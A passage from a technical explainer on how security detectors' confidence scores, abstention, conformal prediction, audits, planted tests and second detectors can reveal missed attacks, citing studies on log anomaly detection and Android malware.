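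2. For each group, train an autoencoder on the hidden states of the correct verdicts. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, and it does this well only for inputs like those in its training data. The reconstruction error therefore measures how far a new log lies from the correctly classified ones.
3. Use the known errors to set two cutoffs for each group, which divide the logs into low, middle and high distance. The operator decides how many of the errors the high range should capture and how many logs it may include.
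4. Adjust the confidence and keep the verdict. At low distance it goes to 1 or moves toward it, at middle distance it stays the same, and at high distance it drops to just above 0.5 or moves toward that value.

Where LoRD moves the confidence gradually, the new value is

$$c_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,c + \alpha q, \qquad \alpha = 1 - e^{-\Delta/s},$$

where $q$ is the target, $\Delta$ the distance from the cutoff and $s$ a scale that sets how quickly the adjustment grows. A "normal" verdict with a confidence of 0.99 drops to about 0.68 if the log lies one unit of $s$ beyond the cutoff, and to 0.52 at three units.

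The team tested LoRD on logs from four supercomputers, split by time so that the test logs came last. This table gives the average confidence of two of the five detectors when they misclassified anomalous logs. LogRobust is a neural network built for logs, and GPT-2 is a small language model from 2019.

| Logs | LogRobust, original | LogRobust, temperature scaling | LogRobust, LoRD | GPT-2, original | GPT-2, temperature scaling | GPT-2, LoRD |
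|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGL | 0.987 | 0.973 | 0.577 | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.566 |
| Spirit | 0.957 | 0.936 | 0.506 | 0.936 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Liberty | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.502 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.590 |
| Thunderbird | 0.926 | 0.929 | 0.619 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.534 |

Temperature scaling barely changed confidence on these errors, and for GPT-2 on Spirit it raised it. LoRD reduced confidence on the errors nearly to 0.5. With LoRD, LogRobust's confidence in the anomalies it recognized stayed between 0.986 and 0.999 on the three sets of logs for which the paper gives this figure. This required a separate autoencoder for each verdict. When the team used a single one for both, confidence in recognized anomalies fell to between 0.56 and 0.74.

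LoRD also lowers confidence in normal logs that the detector classified correctly. With LoRD, LogRobust's average confidence in these logs was 0.942 on Spirit and 0.916 on Liberty. The paper gives no comparable figures for the original detector, so the size of the drop is unknown. But if LoRD had set some of these logs to 0.5 and left the rest at 1, it would have marked about 12% of them as doubtful on Spirit and 17% on Liberty. Someone would then have to review many harmless logs to find the missed anomalies. Confidence in false alarms also stayed high, at 0.901 on Spirit and 0.812 on Liberty, because LoRD is designed to be cautious about lowering confidence in alerts.

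LoRD is not strictly a calibration method. Nearly all the normal logs whose confidence it lowers to 0.5 are classified correctly, so 0.5 is far too low for them, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that ECE may get worse. An anomaly that the detector misses at low distance gets a confidence of exactly 1. This was evidently rare for LogRobust on Spirit and Liberty, but another detector, NeuralLog, still had an average confidence of 0.68 on its errors on Liberty, so a substantial share of them must have kept high confidence.

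Like the error probes for language models, LoRD needs access to hidden states and examples of misses. The team warns that LoRD's cutoffs become less stable when such examples are scarce, and a very accurate detector produces few of them.

*Enhancing Trustworthiness in ML-Based Network Intrusion Detection with Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) proposes a similar method for network traffic that avoids the need for known errors. It measures how far an input's hidden state lies from the average one in training, allowing for how much the hidden states normally vary. The cutoff $\tilde{d}$ is the distance that 99.5% of ordinary validation inputs stay below. For an input at a greater distance $d$, the method adds

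$$\delta = 2\epsilon\left(\sigma\!\left(\frac{d}{\tilde{d}} - 1\right) - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

to the detector's uncertainty, where $\epsilon$ is the highest uncertainty possible, an even split over all classes. At twice the cutoff the addition is 46% of the maximum, and at four times the cutoff it is 91%. This should help with attacks that look unlike anything in the training data. An attacker who copies files at an employee's normal rate would probably stay below the cutoff, and the method would add nothing.

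### Low calibration errors in intrusion detection

Very low ECE has been reported for several recent intrusion detectors. Yang and Shami (2025), in *Toward Autonomous and Efficient Cybersecurity*, built detectors from decision trees and automated the choice of features and settings. Jamshidi (2026), in *Semantic Multi-Agent Intrusion Detection for IoT*, used four language-model agents based on GPT-5.3 to propose, challenge and settle on an explanation for each traffic sample from connected devices.

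| Detector | Test data | Test cases | Share of attacks | Errors | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Shami, LightGBM | CICIDS2017 | 5,360 | 32% | 13 | 0.0001 |
| Yang and Shami, XGBoost | IoTID20 | 6,258 | 94% | 43 | 0.0002 |
| Jamshidi | CICIoT2023 | 706 | 50% | 29 | 0.041 |

These figures are hard to accept. The LightGBM detector had an accuracy of 99.757% and an average confidence of 99.91%, so its ECE must be at least 0.0015, about fifteen times the reported value. The averages Jamshidi reports imply an ECE of at least 0.05. Both papers may have used a nonstandard formula.

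The averages reveal more than the reported ECE. An average confidence of 99.91% over 5,360 verdicts implies about five errors, and the LightGBM detector made 13. Even if all its doubt had fallen on those 13 verdicts, its average confidence on them would have been above 0.6. (The paper defines average confidence as the probability of the true class. That could not exceed 99.88% at this accuracy, so the figure is evidently the confidence in the verdict.)

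The system's design may contribute to this. When choosing a model, Yang and Shami's program selects for high average confidence, a good F1 score and speed, and the average includes confidence in wrong verdicts as well as right ones. Raising confidence this way improves calibration only if the detector was underconfident.

In Jamshidi's test, confidence averaged 0.91 for correct verdicts and 0.73 for wrong ones, so low confidence is a useful sign of error. But 24 of the 29 errors were false alarms, so the 0.73 average is a poor guide to confidence on misses. If all five misses had a confidence of 0.95 and the false alarms averaged 0.68, the average for all errors would still be 0.73.

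Wadood, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Multi-Agent Ransomware Analysis Using AutoGen*, report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.017 for a system that identifies ransomware families, compared with 0.020 for a simpler version, a difference that was not statistically significant. They balanced their 3,000 samples by duplicating some files, apparently before separating training from validation data, so the system may have been tested on copies of files it had trained on. The duplicates seem to make up only about 4% of the samples, so their effect was probably small.

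Low ECE on such datasets shows that confidence can match accuracy when the test data resembles the training data. One difference on a company's network is the base rate, the share of inputs that are attacks. The detector in Jamshidi's test flagged 98.6% of attacks and 6.8% of harmless traffic, and 93.5% of its alerts were real. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, the same rates would make only 1.4% of its alerts real, and its confidence in them would have to drop to match.

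Drift is another difference. Yang and Shami drew their test cases at random from the same recordings as the training data, which can hide drift, as it did in the Android malware tests. Jamshidi tested the detector on three other collections of traffic, and its accuracy fell from 95.9% to between 87.2% and 90.1%. The paper reports no ECE for those collections, although measuring it there would have been the better test of whether confidence falls along with accuracy.

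A company could measure calibration on its own traffic, but doing so for "clean" verdicts takes a very large number of labels. In the example with a million events a day, analysts who checked a random sample of 10,000 events without an alert would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one miss. If recall then halved, the chance would be about 42%. In both cases, the analysts would most likely find no errors and record an accuracy of 100%.

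## Referring doubtful cases to a person

A random sample of "clean" verdicts rarely contains a miss, so a team with time for a few hundred reviews would rather review the verdicts most likely to be wrong. Abstention can select them automatically. The system withholds its verdict on doubtful cases and refers them to a person or another check. Its coverage is the share of cases on which it still gives a verdict.

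### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a missed attack costs a company 1,000, a false alarm 10 and a review 2. Assume also that reviewers are always right, although real reviewers sometimes make mistakes. If an event has a probability $p$ of being an attack, closing it costs $1000p$ on average, blocking it costs $10(1-p)$, and referring it costs 2.

| Probability of an attack | Cost of closing | Cost of blocking | Cost of referring | Cheapest |
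|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 2 | close |
| 0.01 | 10 | 9.9 | 2 | refer |
| 0.5 | 500 | 5 | 2 | refer |
| 0.9 | 900 | 1 | 2 | block |

Closing is cheaper than referring when $1000p < 2$, so the company should close events with a probability below 0.002. Blocking is cheaper than referring when $10(1-p) < 2$, which means above 0.8. Everything in between should go to a reviewer. With $L_m$, $L_f$ and $L_r$ as the costs of a miss, a false alarm and a review, the company should refer an event when

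$$\frac{L_r}{L_m} < p < 1 - \frac{L_r}{L_f}.$$

This is a form of Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who wrote about the option to abstain in a 1957 paper on character recognition. A miss costs so much here that the rule refers even a "clean" verdict with a confidence of 0.99, because the remaining 1% chance of an attack costs 10 on average, five times as much as the review.

The rule requires calibrated probabilities. If 1% of the events with a score of 0.001 are really attacks, rather than 0.1%, the company still closes them all, at an average cost of 10 each, when it could have had them reviewed for 2 each.

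But even with perfect calibration, the rule closes an attack that scores 0.0005, because closing it has an expected cost of 0.5 and a review costs 2. One event in 2,000 with that score is an attack, and finding it would take 2,000 reviews at a total cost of 4,000, four times the cost of the miss. Closing the whole group is therefore the right decision, although the attack in it becomes a silent error. Cheaper reviews would lower the threshold and might get this attack referred, but another attack could score below the new threshold, and no rule that selects cases by score would refer it.

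### Why the order of the cases matters

A risk-coverage curve shows how risk, the share of wrong verdicts among those a system still gives, changes as the system refers more cases. The table lists the ten invented files from the earlier example, three of which the detector misjudged, from the most to the least confident verdict. Each row gives the coverage and risk if the detector keeps its verdicts for that row and the rows above it, and refers the rest.

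| Confidence | Verdict | Coverage | Risk | Risk with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.98 | wrong (miss) | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 30% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.90 | right | 60% | 17% | 0% |
| 0.90 | right | 70% | 14% | 0% |
| 0.88 | wrong (miss) | 80% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.70 | right | 90% | 22% | 22% |
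| 0.62 | wrong (false alarm) | 100% | 30% | 30% |

If the team reviews the three least confident verdicts, it finds two of the three errors, and risk falls from 30% to 14%. Reviewing more cases then raises the risk among the remaining verdicts, because the next verdicts referred are right and the miss at 0.98 remains. The team would have to review nine of the ten files to find that miss. A perfect ranking would put all three errors last, so three reviews would find them all.

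The average of the risk column is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), here 0.237. A perfect ranking of the same verdicts would give 0.065. The difference, 0.172, is the excess AURC (E-AURC), which measures how much worse the confidence ranking is than a perfect one.

Temperature scaling would not expose the miss at 0.98, because it keeps the files in the same order. Calibration does affect how many cases cross a fixed threshold, such as the 0.002 in Chow's rule. For a given number of reviews, only the ranking decides which errors the reviewers get to see. (Platt scaling may reorder alerts relative to "clean" verdicts, but not the "clean" verdicts among themselves.)

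### The gap from a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, examined what keeps real systems from this ideal. If a classifier's accuracy without abstention is $a$, the best accuracy it can reach at coverage $c$ is

$$\overline{\text{acc}}(a, c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a. \end{cases}$$

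For the ten files, $a$ is 0.7. At 80% coverage, the best possible accuracy is 0.875 and the actual accuracy is 0.75, so the gap is 0.125.

Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources. Some cases are ambiguous, so no model could get them all right. The model may be too simple for the task. It may rank its verdicts badly. Measuring on a limited sample adds chance variation. Finally, training may stop short of the best solution, or the data may change afterwards. The paper combines the five into a formal upper bound, which is more useful as a list of causes than for calculation. As printed, its definition of the second term would give the worst possible value to a model that correctly labels a plainly harmless file as harmless.

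Rabanser and Papernot trained three image networks of different sizes on photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling consistently reduced ECE but left the gap largely unchanged. With more than two classes, temperature scaling can slightly change the order of the cases, which explains the small improvements other researchers have found. Methods that sort scores into a few bins can do harm, because all cases in a bin then have the same confidence and the choice among them becomes random. The gap grew when Rabanser and Papernot corrupted the images or took them from a different hospital than the training data, so abstention is least reliable when the data has changed.

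The paper also describes a test that a security team could run. The team trains a second model to predict which of the detector's verdicts are wrong. If this model predicts errors better than the detector's own confidence does, the ranking has room for improvement. One limitation for security is that the paper counts all errors equally, while in the cost example a miss is a hundred times as expensive as a false alarm.

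### Disagreement between models

To improve the ranking, a system needs information that a single score doesn't contain. An ensemble provides this information by averaging the results of several networks of the same kind, each trained from a different random starting point.

Suppose one network gives two files a threat score of 0.02 each, rating both "clean" verdicts as equally safe. Four more networks also give the first file 0.02, but they give the second file 0.02, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.90. Averaged across all five networks, the scores are 0.02 and 0.32, so the ensemble puts the second file much closer to the front of the review queue. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, ensembles of five networks reduced the gap more than any other method they tried.

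Training and running five networks takes about five times as much computation as one. In his thesis, Rabanser reduces the computation by comparing intermediate versions of one network saved during its training. Neither approach helps when every network or saved version mistakes an attack for harmless activity. The networks share their training data and features, so they often share errors, as did the five agent designs that all dismissed the same 26 attacks in Tsegai and colleagues' test.

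### Distance from the training data

Another approach is to measure how far a case lies from anything in the training data. *CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) does this for security software with a neural network that compresses each file into a short list of numbers. The method finds the center of each known class and how much the distance from that center normally varies. For a new file, it divides the distance from each center by that class's normal variation and takes the smallest result. The system flags a file that is far from every center, because it is probably of a new kind.

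Yang and colleagues built CADE to find previously unseen families of malware or network attacks, and they report that it does so effectively. Finding wrong verdicts is a different task, because a detector may classify an unfamiliar file correctly and misclassify one that looks familiar.

Herzog and colleagues tested an adapted version of CADE on Android malware. About 8% of all verdicts were wrong, but the error rate was 16.8% among the 1% of apps closest to a center, whose verdicts CADE ranked as least doubtful. Ranking verdicts by distance did worse than ranking them at random until coverage reached about 35%. Evidently many of the missed malicious apps lay where harmless apps usually lie, so their distance did not mark the verdicts as doubtful. Ranking verdicts by doubt goes beyond CADE's original purpose, but a security team needs such a ranking to decide which verdicts to refer to a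 person.

### How unusual a case is for its class

Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, use a comparison with past cases that got the same verdict. Their system, Transcendent, first needs a nonconformity measure, a number that is higher the less a case resembles the known members of a class. This can be a distance or simply the classifier's own confidence with the sign reversed. If $\alpha^*$ is the value for a new case and $S$ the set of values for known members of the predicted class, the p-value is

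$$p = \frac{|\{\alpha \in S : \alpha \ge \alpha^*\}|}{|S|},$$

the share of known members that are at least as unusual. The system rejects the verdict if the p-value is below a threshold, which it sets separately for each class.

This can change the order of cases even when the nonconformity measure is just the confidence. For example, a detector might give a "clean" verdict with a confidence of 0.97 but be more confident than that about 98% of known harmless apps. The p-value is then 0.02, so the verdict looks doubtful. A "threat" verdict with a confidence of 0.90 may have a p-value of 0.5 if half of all known malware scores no higher. Ranking by p-value therefore sends the "clean" verdict to a reviewer first, even though its confidence is higher.

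But if the nonconformity measure is the detector's own confidence, the p-values rank the "clean" verdicts in the same order as the confidence does. A malicious app that the detector scores as harmless as a typical harmless app gets a high p-value, so Transcendent accepts the verdict. Barbero and colleagues point out that the method depends on the nonconformity measure, since a poor one can't separate valid verdicts from invalid ones.

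### What conformal prediction guarantees

These p-values come from conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible labels instead of one verdict. It calculates a p-value for every label and keeps the labels whose p-value is above a chosen error level $\varepsilon$. If "clean" has a p-value of 0.32 and "threat" has one of 0.08, the set contains both labels at an error level of 5%, only "clean" at 10%, and neither at 40%. A security team can act automatically on sets with one label and refer cases with two labels or none to a person.

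Conformal prediction offers something the other methods lack, a mathematical guarantee:

$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1 - \varepsilon,$$

where $C(X)$ is the set for case $X$ and $Y$ its true label. The proof needs past and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Take 999 past cases and a new one, and arrange all 1,000 by how unusual each is for its true label. If they are exchangeable, the new case is equally likely to be in any position, so it has a 5% chance of being among the 50 most unusual. With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, only then does the method drop the true label.

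The argument holds for any model, however bad. A bad model just produces many sets with both labels. But the guarantee is only an average over all cases, so two problems are still possible.

The first problem is that the guarantee applies to events on average, so it can hold even when the sets omit the true label for every rare threat. Suppose 1,000 of a million events are attacks, and the sets include the true label for 951,000 harmless events but don't include "threat" for any of the attacks. Coverage is 95.1%, which meets a 95% guarantee. Calibrating each class separately fixes this for attacks as a group, but it needs enough labeled attacks, and one type of attack can still account for most of the errors.

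The other problem is that the guarantee covers the sets as a whole, so the error rate can be much higher among the cases that nobody reviews. Out of 10,000 cases, the 5% level allows 500 sets without the true label. If 8,000 cases get both labels, their sets can't be wrong, so all 500 errors may be among the other 2,000. In that case, if each of those 2,000 sets contains one label, a quarter of the automatic verdicts are wrong.

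Exchangeability also fails when malware changes over time, or when an attacker keeps only the files that the detector lets through. Transcendent, a system by Barbero and colleagues, treats a new case as a sign of drift if both labels have low p-values, because the case then probably doesn't come from the same source as the old ones. This works for attacks that look unlike the old cases, but an attack that resembles harmless activity breaks exchangeability without lowering the p-value for the harmless label.

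### When unfamiliar inputs can be detected at all

Better distance measures may not solve this, because there are limits to what any method can learn from familiar data alone. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that sees only familiar classes in training and later has to classify familiar inputs correctly and flag all others. In the paper, this task counts as learnable if, as the training data grows, some algorithm approaches the best result its type of model can achieve, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are within a given range of possibilities.

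If that range includes everything, no algorithm succeeds, except for trivial types of model. The main obstacle is overlap, where the same input can come from a familiar or an unfamiliar source. Suppose one combination of features makes up 1% of harmless activity and 10% of the activity in a new attack. If both kinds of error count equally, flagging it is right when

$$0.10\,\alpha > 0.01\,(1-\alpha),$$

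where $\alpha$ is the attack's share of all activity. That means above about 9%. The training data contains no attacks, so it reveals neither $\alpha$ nor the 10%, and more data of the same kind doesn't help.

Fang and colleagues prove that, for neural networks trained on a single familiar class, detecting unfamiliar data is not learnable if it overlaps at all with the familiar data. Anomaly detectors that learn only normal activity are trained this way. The thief who copies documents at an employee's usual rate creates such an overlap, unless the detector has a feature that distinguishes the thief from the employee.

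Even without overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, detection is learnable with the standard fully connected networks in the paper only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. But if unfamiliar inputs always keep some minimum distance from familiar ones, then under suitable conditions detection is learnable, and a simple method that measures the distance to the nearest training examples works. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) confirms that detection can fail without overlap, but finds that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability.

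These theorems concern guarantees that hold for every possibility in the range, so a particular detector may well catch a particular new attack. But the theorems rule out a universal method for recognizing the unfamiliar, and they suggest that the attacks easiest to refer to a person are those not designed to look normal.

### Sixteen confidence scores on Android malware

Herzog and colleagues have run the most thorough experiment on how well abstention works over several years in malware detection. Their evaluation framework, AURORA, compares ten Android malware classifiers. Some of these produce more than one confidence score, and the team also built four versions of Transcendent, bringing the total to sixteen scores.

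The team first trained the classifiers on 67,953 labeled apps from 2021. Each month, every classifier labeled the new apps, and the team then gave it the correct labels for 400 of them, chosen by how uncertain the classifier was. The team used the first half of 2022 to set the first referral thresholds, and the results cover the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024. At the start of each month, the team set the threshold so that it would have referred 400 apps a month over the previous six months. Setting the threshold this way requires no labels, so a company could do the same.

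In the table, "errors found" is the share of a month's wrong verdicts that fall among the 400 least confident verdicts. Picking 400 apps at random would find 11.7% of them. E-AURC is multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

| Classifier and source of doubt | F1, all apps | E-AURC | Errors found | Apps referred | F1, accepted apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | 43.5% | 5.41 | 30.6% | 10.3% | 43.6% |
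| RAMDA | 41.5% | 6.15 | 30.1% | 11.2% | 34.2% |
| HCC, confidence | 39.1% | 5.36 | 27.4% | 10.2% | 25.8% |
| HCC, comparison with similar apps | 39.1% | 7.12 | 17.2% | 16.2% | 43.2% |
| DeepDrebin | 38.5% | 4.53 | 30.3% | 9.9% | 31.1% |
| CADE, confidence | 38.3% | 7.04 | 21.4% | 23.6% | 2.7% |
| CADE, distance | 38.3% | 8.20 | 18.0% | 12.7% | 42.5% |
| TIF | 38.3% | 5.68 | 27.5% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
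| Random forest | 37.8% | 4.99 | 29.6% | 10.9% | 24.7% |
| Drebin | 30.4% | 5.18 | 29.7% | 10.1% | 23.1% |
| MalCertain | 29.7% | 6.35 | 28.4% | 9.1% | 24.7% |
| SecSVM | 26.8% | 5.61 | 27.4% | 9.6% | 22.5% |
| Transcendent on DeepDrebin, five-part calibration | 38.4% | 4.70 | 26.7% | 11.4% | 45.4% |
| Transcendent on DeepDrebin, one-part calibration | 37.7% | 4.87 | 25.3% | 11.2% | 44.2% |
| Transcendent on Drebin, five-part calibration | 32.2% | 5.17 | 27.2% | 9.9% | 38.2% |
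| Transcendent on Drebin, one-part calibration | 31.5% | 5.24 | 27.2% | 9.9% | 37.5% |

All sixteen scores beat random selection, so the classifiers' outputs contain some sign of their errors, but only a weak one. Even the best score put fewer than a third of the errors among the 400 least confident verdicts, so the company would act on about seven in ten errors without review.

DRMD had the best F1 score of the classifiers, but not the best ranking by E-AURC. When the team allowed only 50, 100 or 200 labels a month, DRMD still always had the highest F1, while either DeepDrebin or a Transcendent version of it had the lowest E-AURC. With 400 reviews, DRMD found slightly more errors than any other method, so it ranks its least confident verdicts well. It does worse with its most confident verdicts, where 13.0% of the top 1% were wrong, compared with 5.5% of the top 10%. E-AURC penalizes such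 errors heavily because they remain however many cases the team refers.

### Why abstention lowered F1

Referring cases reduced F1 on the accepted apps for nine of the sixteen scores. This can happen even when the referred verdicts are the doubtful ones. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, and a detector catches 40 of them, misses 60 and raises 40 false alarms, which gives an F1 score of 0.44. The 50 least confident verdicts, which are referred to a person, consist of 25 correct alerts, 20 false alarms and 5 misses. The remaining verdicts include 15 correct alerts, 20 false alarms and 55 misses, so F1 drops to 0.29.

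The company may still be better off. If the reviewers judge all 50 cases correctly, the company finds 45 malicious apps instead of 40 and has half as many false alarms. Herzog and colleagues note that F1 on accepted apps doesn't measure the joint result of software and analysts. The drop in F1 does show that the score mostly referred alerts, which a person might have looked at anyway, and did not refer most of the misses.

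All four versions of Transcendent improved F1 on the accepted apps by 6.0 to 7.0 percentage points, and by 0.7 to 3.7 points with fewer labels. Their overall rankings were at most marginally better than those of the classifiers they were built on. The gain likely comes from comparing each verdict with others of the same class, which keeps borderline alerts from filling the review queue.

The two HCC rows make the same point, since they share every verdict and differ only in the score. The comparison with similar apps ranked errors much worse than ordinary confidence did, yet it raised F1 on accepted apps by 4.1 points where confidence lowered it by 13.3. It also referred many more apps, so the two results aren't fully comparable. (The extreme figure for CADE's confidence is partly an artifact. Many of its scores were tied, so the threshold could not hit its target.)

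### Rankings that wear out

Thirteen of the sixteen scores became worse at separating wrong verdicts from right ones over the 30 months. One measure of this is the probability that a wrong verdict gets a lower confidence than a right one, which is 0.5 for a random ranking. For HCC's comparison with similar apps, this probability fell from 0.62 in the first six months to 0.48 in the last six. It fell more for the Transcendent versions than for the classifiers they are built on. The drop was from 0.71 to 0.61 for the version with the highest F1 on accepted apps, and from 0.72 to 0.65 for plain DeepDrebin.

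Resetting the threshold every month did not keep the workload on target either. Thirteen scores referred fewer apps than planned on average, which looks to analysts like a quieter month, and the shortfall grew for twelve of those scores.

Herzog and colleagues repeated part of the comparison, using five of the methods, on three older collections of Android apps, with far more encouraging results. With 400 reviews a month, the best score on each collection found 60% to 85% of the errors, although the 85% was on AndroZoo, where random selection would already have found 37%. Referring cases improved F1 on the accepted apps for DeepDrebin and all four Transcendent versions, on every collection and with every number of labels tested.

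Whether the best classifier is also the best at ranking its errors depends partly on the data. On AndroZoo, HCC always had the highest F1, but a Transcendent version of Drebin ranked errors best. On the other two collections, the method with the highest F1 also ranked errors best in six of eight comparisons. CADE's scores ranked errors worst in almost every comparison.

These collections change more slowly than the recent one, which probably explains much of the difference. All four collections contain only Android apps. The experiment also assumes that analysts label every app correctly and immediately, so a real team would probably get somewhat weaker results.

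A stable F1 score doesn't guarantee that a detector's confidence will keep ranking its verdicts equally well, either. On AndroZoo with 50 labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.8 points a month, while the probability that its confidence was lower for a wrong verdict than for a right one fell from 0.76 to 0.46. By the end, a team that reviewed the least confident verdicts would have been relying on a ranking slightly worse than chance.

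## Finding errors by checks outside the model

When a detector's confidence doesn't reveal its misses, a security team can look for them by investigating randomly chosen events, planting its own threats, running another detector on the same events, or monitoring the detector's input data.

### Random audits

In the example with a million events a day, analysts investigate only the 1,090 alerts. Because of this partial verification, they don't know how many of the other 998,910 events are attacks. In a random audit, they pick some of those events by chance and investigate each as thoroughly as an alert. If a share $p$ of the events are attacks, the chance that $n$ reviews find none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper bound on the miss rate:

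$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last two columns below apply it to the example, where the detector catches 90 attacks a day.

| Reviews, all harmless | Attacks among events without an alert, at most | Missed attacks per day, at most | Recall, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3,000 | 3% |
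| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 300 | 23% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 30 | 75% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 90% |

An audit of 10,000 events that finds no missed attacks is compatible with a recall of 23%. At one minute per event, the 300,000 reviews in the bottom row would take 5,000 hours. They would probably find at least one missed attack, because the detector misses ten a day, which leaves only a 5% chance of finding none. If it missed one a day, that chance would be 74%. The bound assumes that reviewers recognize every attack they look at. If they recognize half, the bound doubles to $6/n$.

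Audits need far fewer reviews to find a miss where misses are common. In a test where half the files were malware, about one in nineteen of the files that Joyce and colleagues' malware detector passed was malicious, so reviewing 60 passed files at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The same detector would need a larger audit where malware is rarer, because fewer of the files it passed would be malicious.

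### Sampling by risk

A team can review fewer events for each missed attack it finds by auditing more heavily where it expects misses. Suppose 10,000 of the events without an alert involve an administrator's account or a program new to the company, and these include eight of the ten missed attacks. A random sample of 1,000 events from this group would contain 0.8 missed attacks on average, compared with 0.01 in a sample of 1,000 from all events.

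To estimate the total, the team divides by the chance of selection. If $\pi_i$ is the probability that the audit picks event $i$, the estimated number of misses is

$$\hat{M} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{misses found}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}.$$

Each miss in the risky group counts as ten, because the team reviewed one event in ten there. The estimate is right on average only if every event has some chance of selection. A team that audits only the risky group will keep estimating eight misses a day after attackers adopt a technique that adds 45 misses among ordinary-looking events. Reviewing 1,000 of the other 988,910 events removes this bias, but each miss found there counts as 989, so the estimate would usually be too low and occasionally far too high.

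Analysts have to choose risky events for the audit using something other than the detector's score. Otherwise the audit largely repeats the review of doubtful cases, and an attack that scored 0.02 falls in the group they rarely check.

### Planted threats

Real attacks are rare, but a team can make as many harmless imitations as it likes. If it plants 100 and the detector catches 90, the detector's recall for such threats is probably between about 83% and 94% (a 95% confidence interval). A random audit would need hundreds of thousands of reviews to estimate recall this precisely.

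The result holds only for threats like the planted ones. If half of the attackers switch to a technique the detector can't recognize, recall on real attacks falls from 90% to 45%, while the same 100 tests still produce about 90 alerts. Someone therefore has to keep adding new techniques to the tests. Developers who know the tests may also tune the detector to pass them, which makes the result a worse guide to how well it detects other threats.

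Airports test screeners with threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The machine records whether the screener flags the threat, then reveals that it was artificial. This measures the screener's recall during ordinary work, and may also improve it by making threats less rare from the screener's point of view. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching images for target objects missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

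Unlike projection, a person carrying a physical object can test whether a real weapon would show up clearly on the X-ray and whether a passenger could get it past the machine in a pocket. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Catching three of 70 puts recall between about 1% and 12%. The testers knew the checkpoints' weaknesses, so the figure describes performance against skilled opponents rather than against everyone who carries a weapon.

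A physical test can also reveal missing coverage. Before the shooting at Antioch High School, a tester could have carried a replica gun through the cafeteria to find out which parts of the room, if any, were covered by cameras running Omnilert's software.

Security teams run harmless versions of known attacks on computer networks and check whether an alert reaches an analyst. Amazon tested its triage agent similarly by replaying past incidents. The agent caught 461 of 475 attacks, which puts its recall for attacks of that kind between about 95% and 98%. The range is narrow because of the number of tests, but it doesn't account for attackers who behave differently from those in the past incidents.

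### A second detector

A second detector can catch attacks that the first one misses, but how many depends on whether they tend to miss the same ones. If each misses a share $q$ of attacks and their misses have correlation $\rho$, both miss

$$P(\text{both miss}) = q^2 + \rho\, q(1-q).$$

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks ($q = 10\%$), both miss 1% of attacks if their misses are independent ($\rho = 0$), 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5, and 10% if they always miss the same attacks.

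Security products miss some of the same malware. Joyce and colleagues found 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products flagged at first. If each product missed half of all new malware independently of the others, a file's chance of escaping all 70 would be $0.5^{70}$, less than one in $10^{21}$. Products can share misses because antivirus companies study the same samples and sometimes copy one another's verdicts, and because a technique that hides a file from one product may hide it from others.

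The five agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues compared also all dismissed the same 26 of 225 attacks. If their errors had been independent, all five would have dismissed at most 22 of the same attacks, and probably far fewer, given how many each design dismissed by itself. All five used the same language model, so a company that wants independent errors would do better to combine detectors that examine different data, such as files and network traffic.

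Correlation also spoils a common way of counting misses. Suppose two detectors each catch 90 of 100 attacks. With independent errors, 81 attacks appear on both lists. The team can then estimate the total as

$$\frac{90 \times 90}{81} = 100,$$

which is correct, even though the two lists together contain only 99 attacks. (Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by catching animals twice.) At a correlation of 0.5, the detectors have 85.5 attacks in common on average and the lists contain 94.5. The formula gives 94.7, so the team concludes that almost nothing has escaped, while 5.5 attacks have. The more errors two detectors share, the more complete their combined list appears.

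### What a drift monitor compares

The methods described so far require someone to determine the correct labels for some events. A drift monitor needs no labels, because it only compares recent data with data from a period when the detector worked well.

Rabanser and colleagues tested how well such comparisons work on images. A picture has too many pixels to compare one by one, so the monitor first reduces each picture to a few numbers. It then runs a two-sample test, which calculates how likely a difference as large as the observed one would be if both sets came from the same source. For a single number, they used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. It computes the share of cases at or below each value $z$ in the old data, $F_p(z)$, and in the new data, $F_q(z)$, and takes the largest gap:

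$$Z = \sup_z |F_p(z) - F_q(z)|$$

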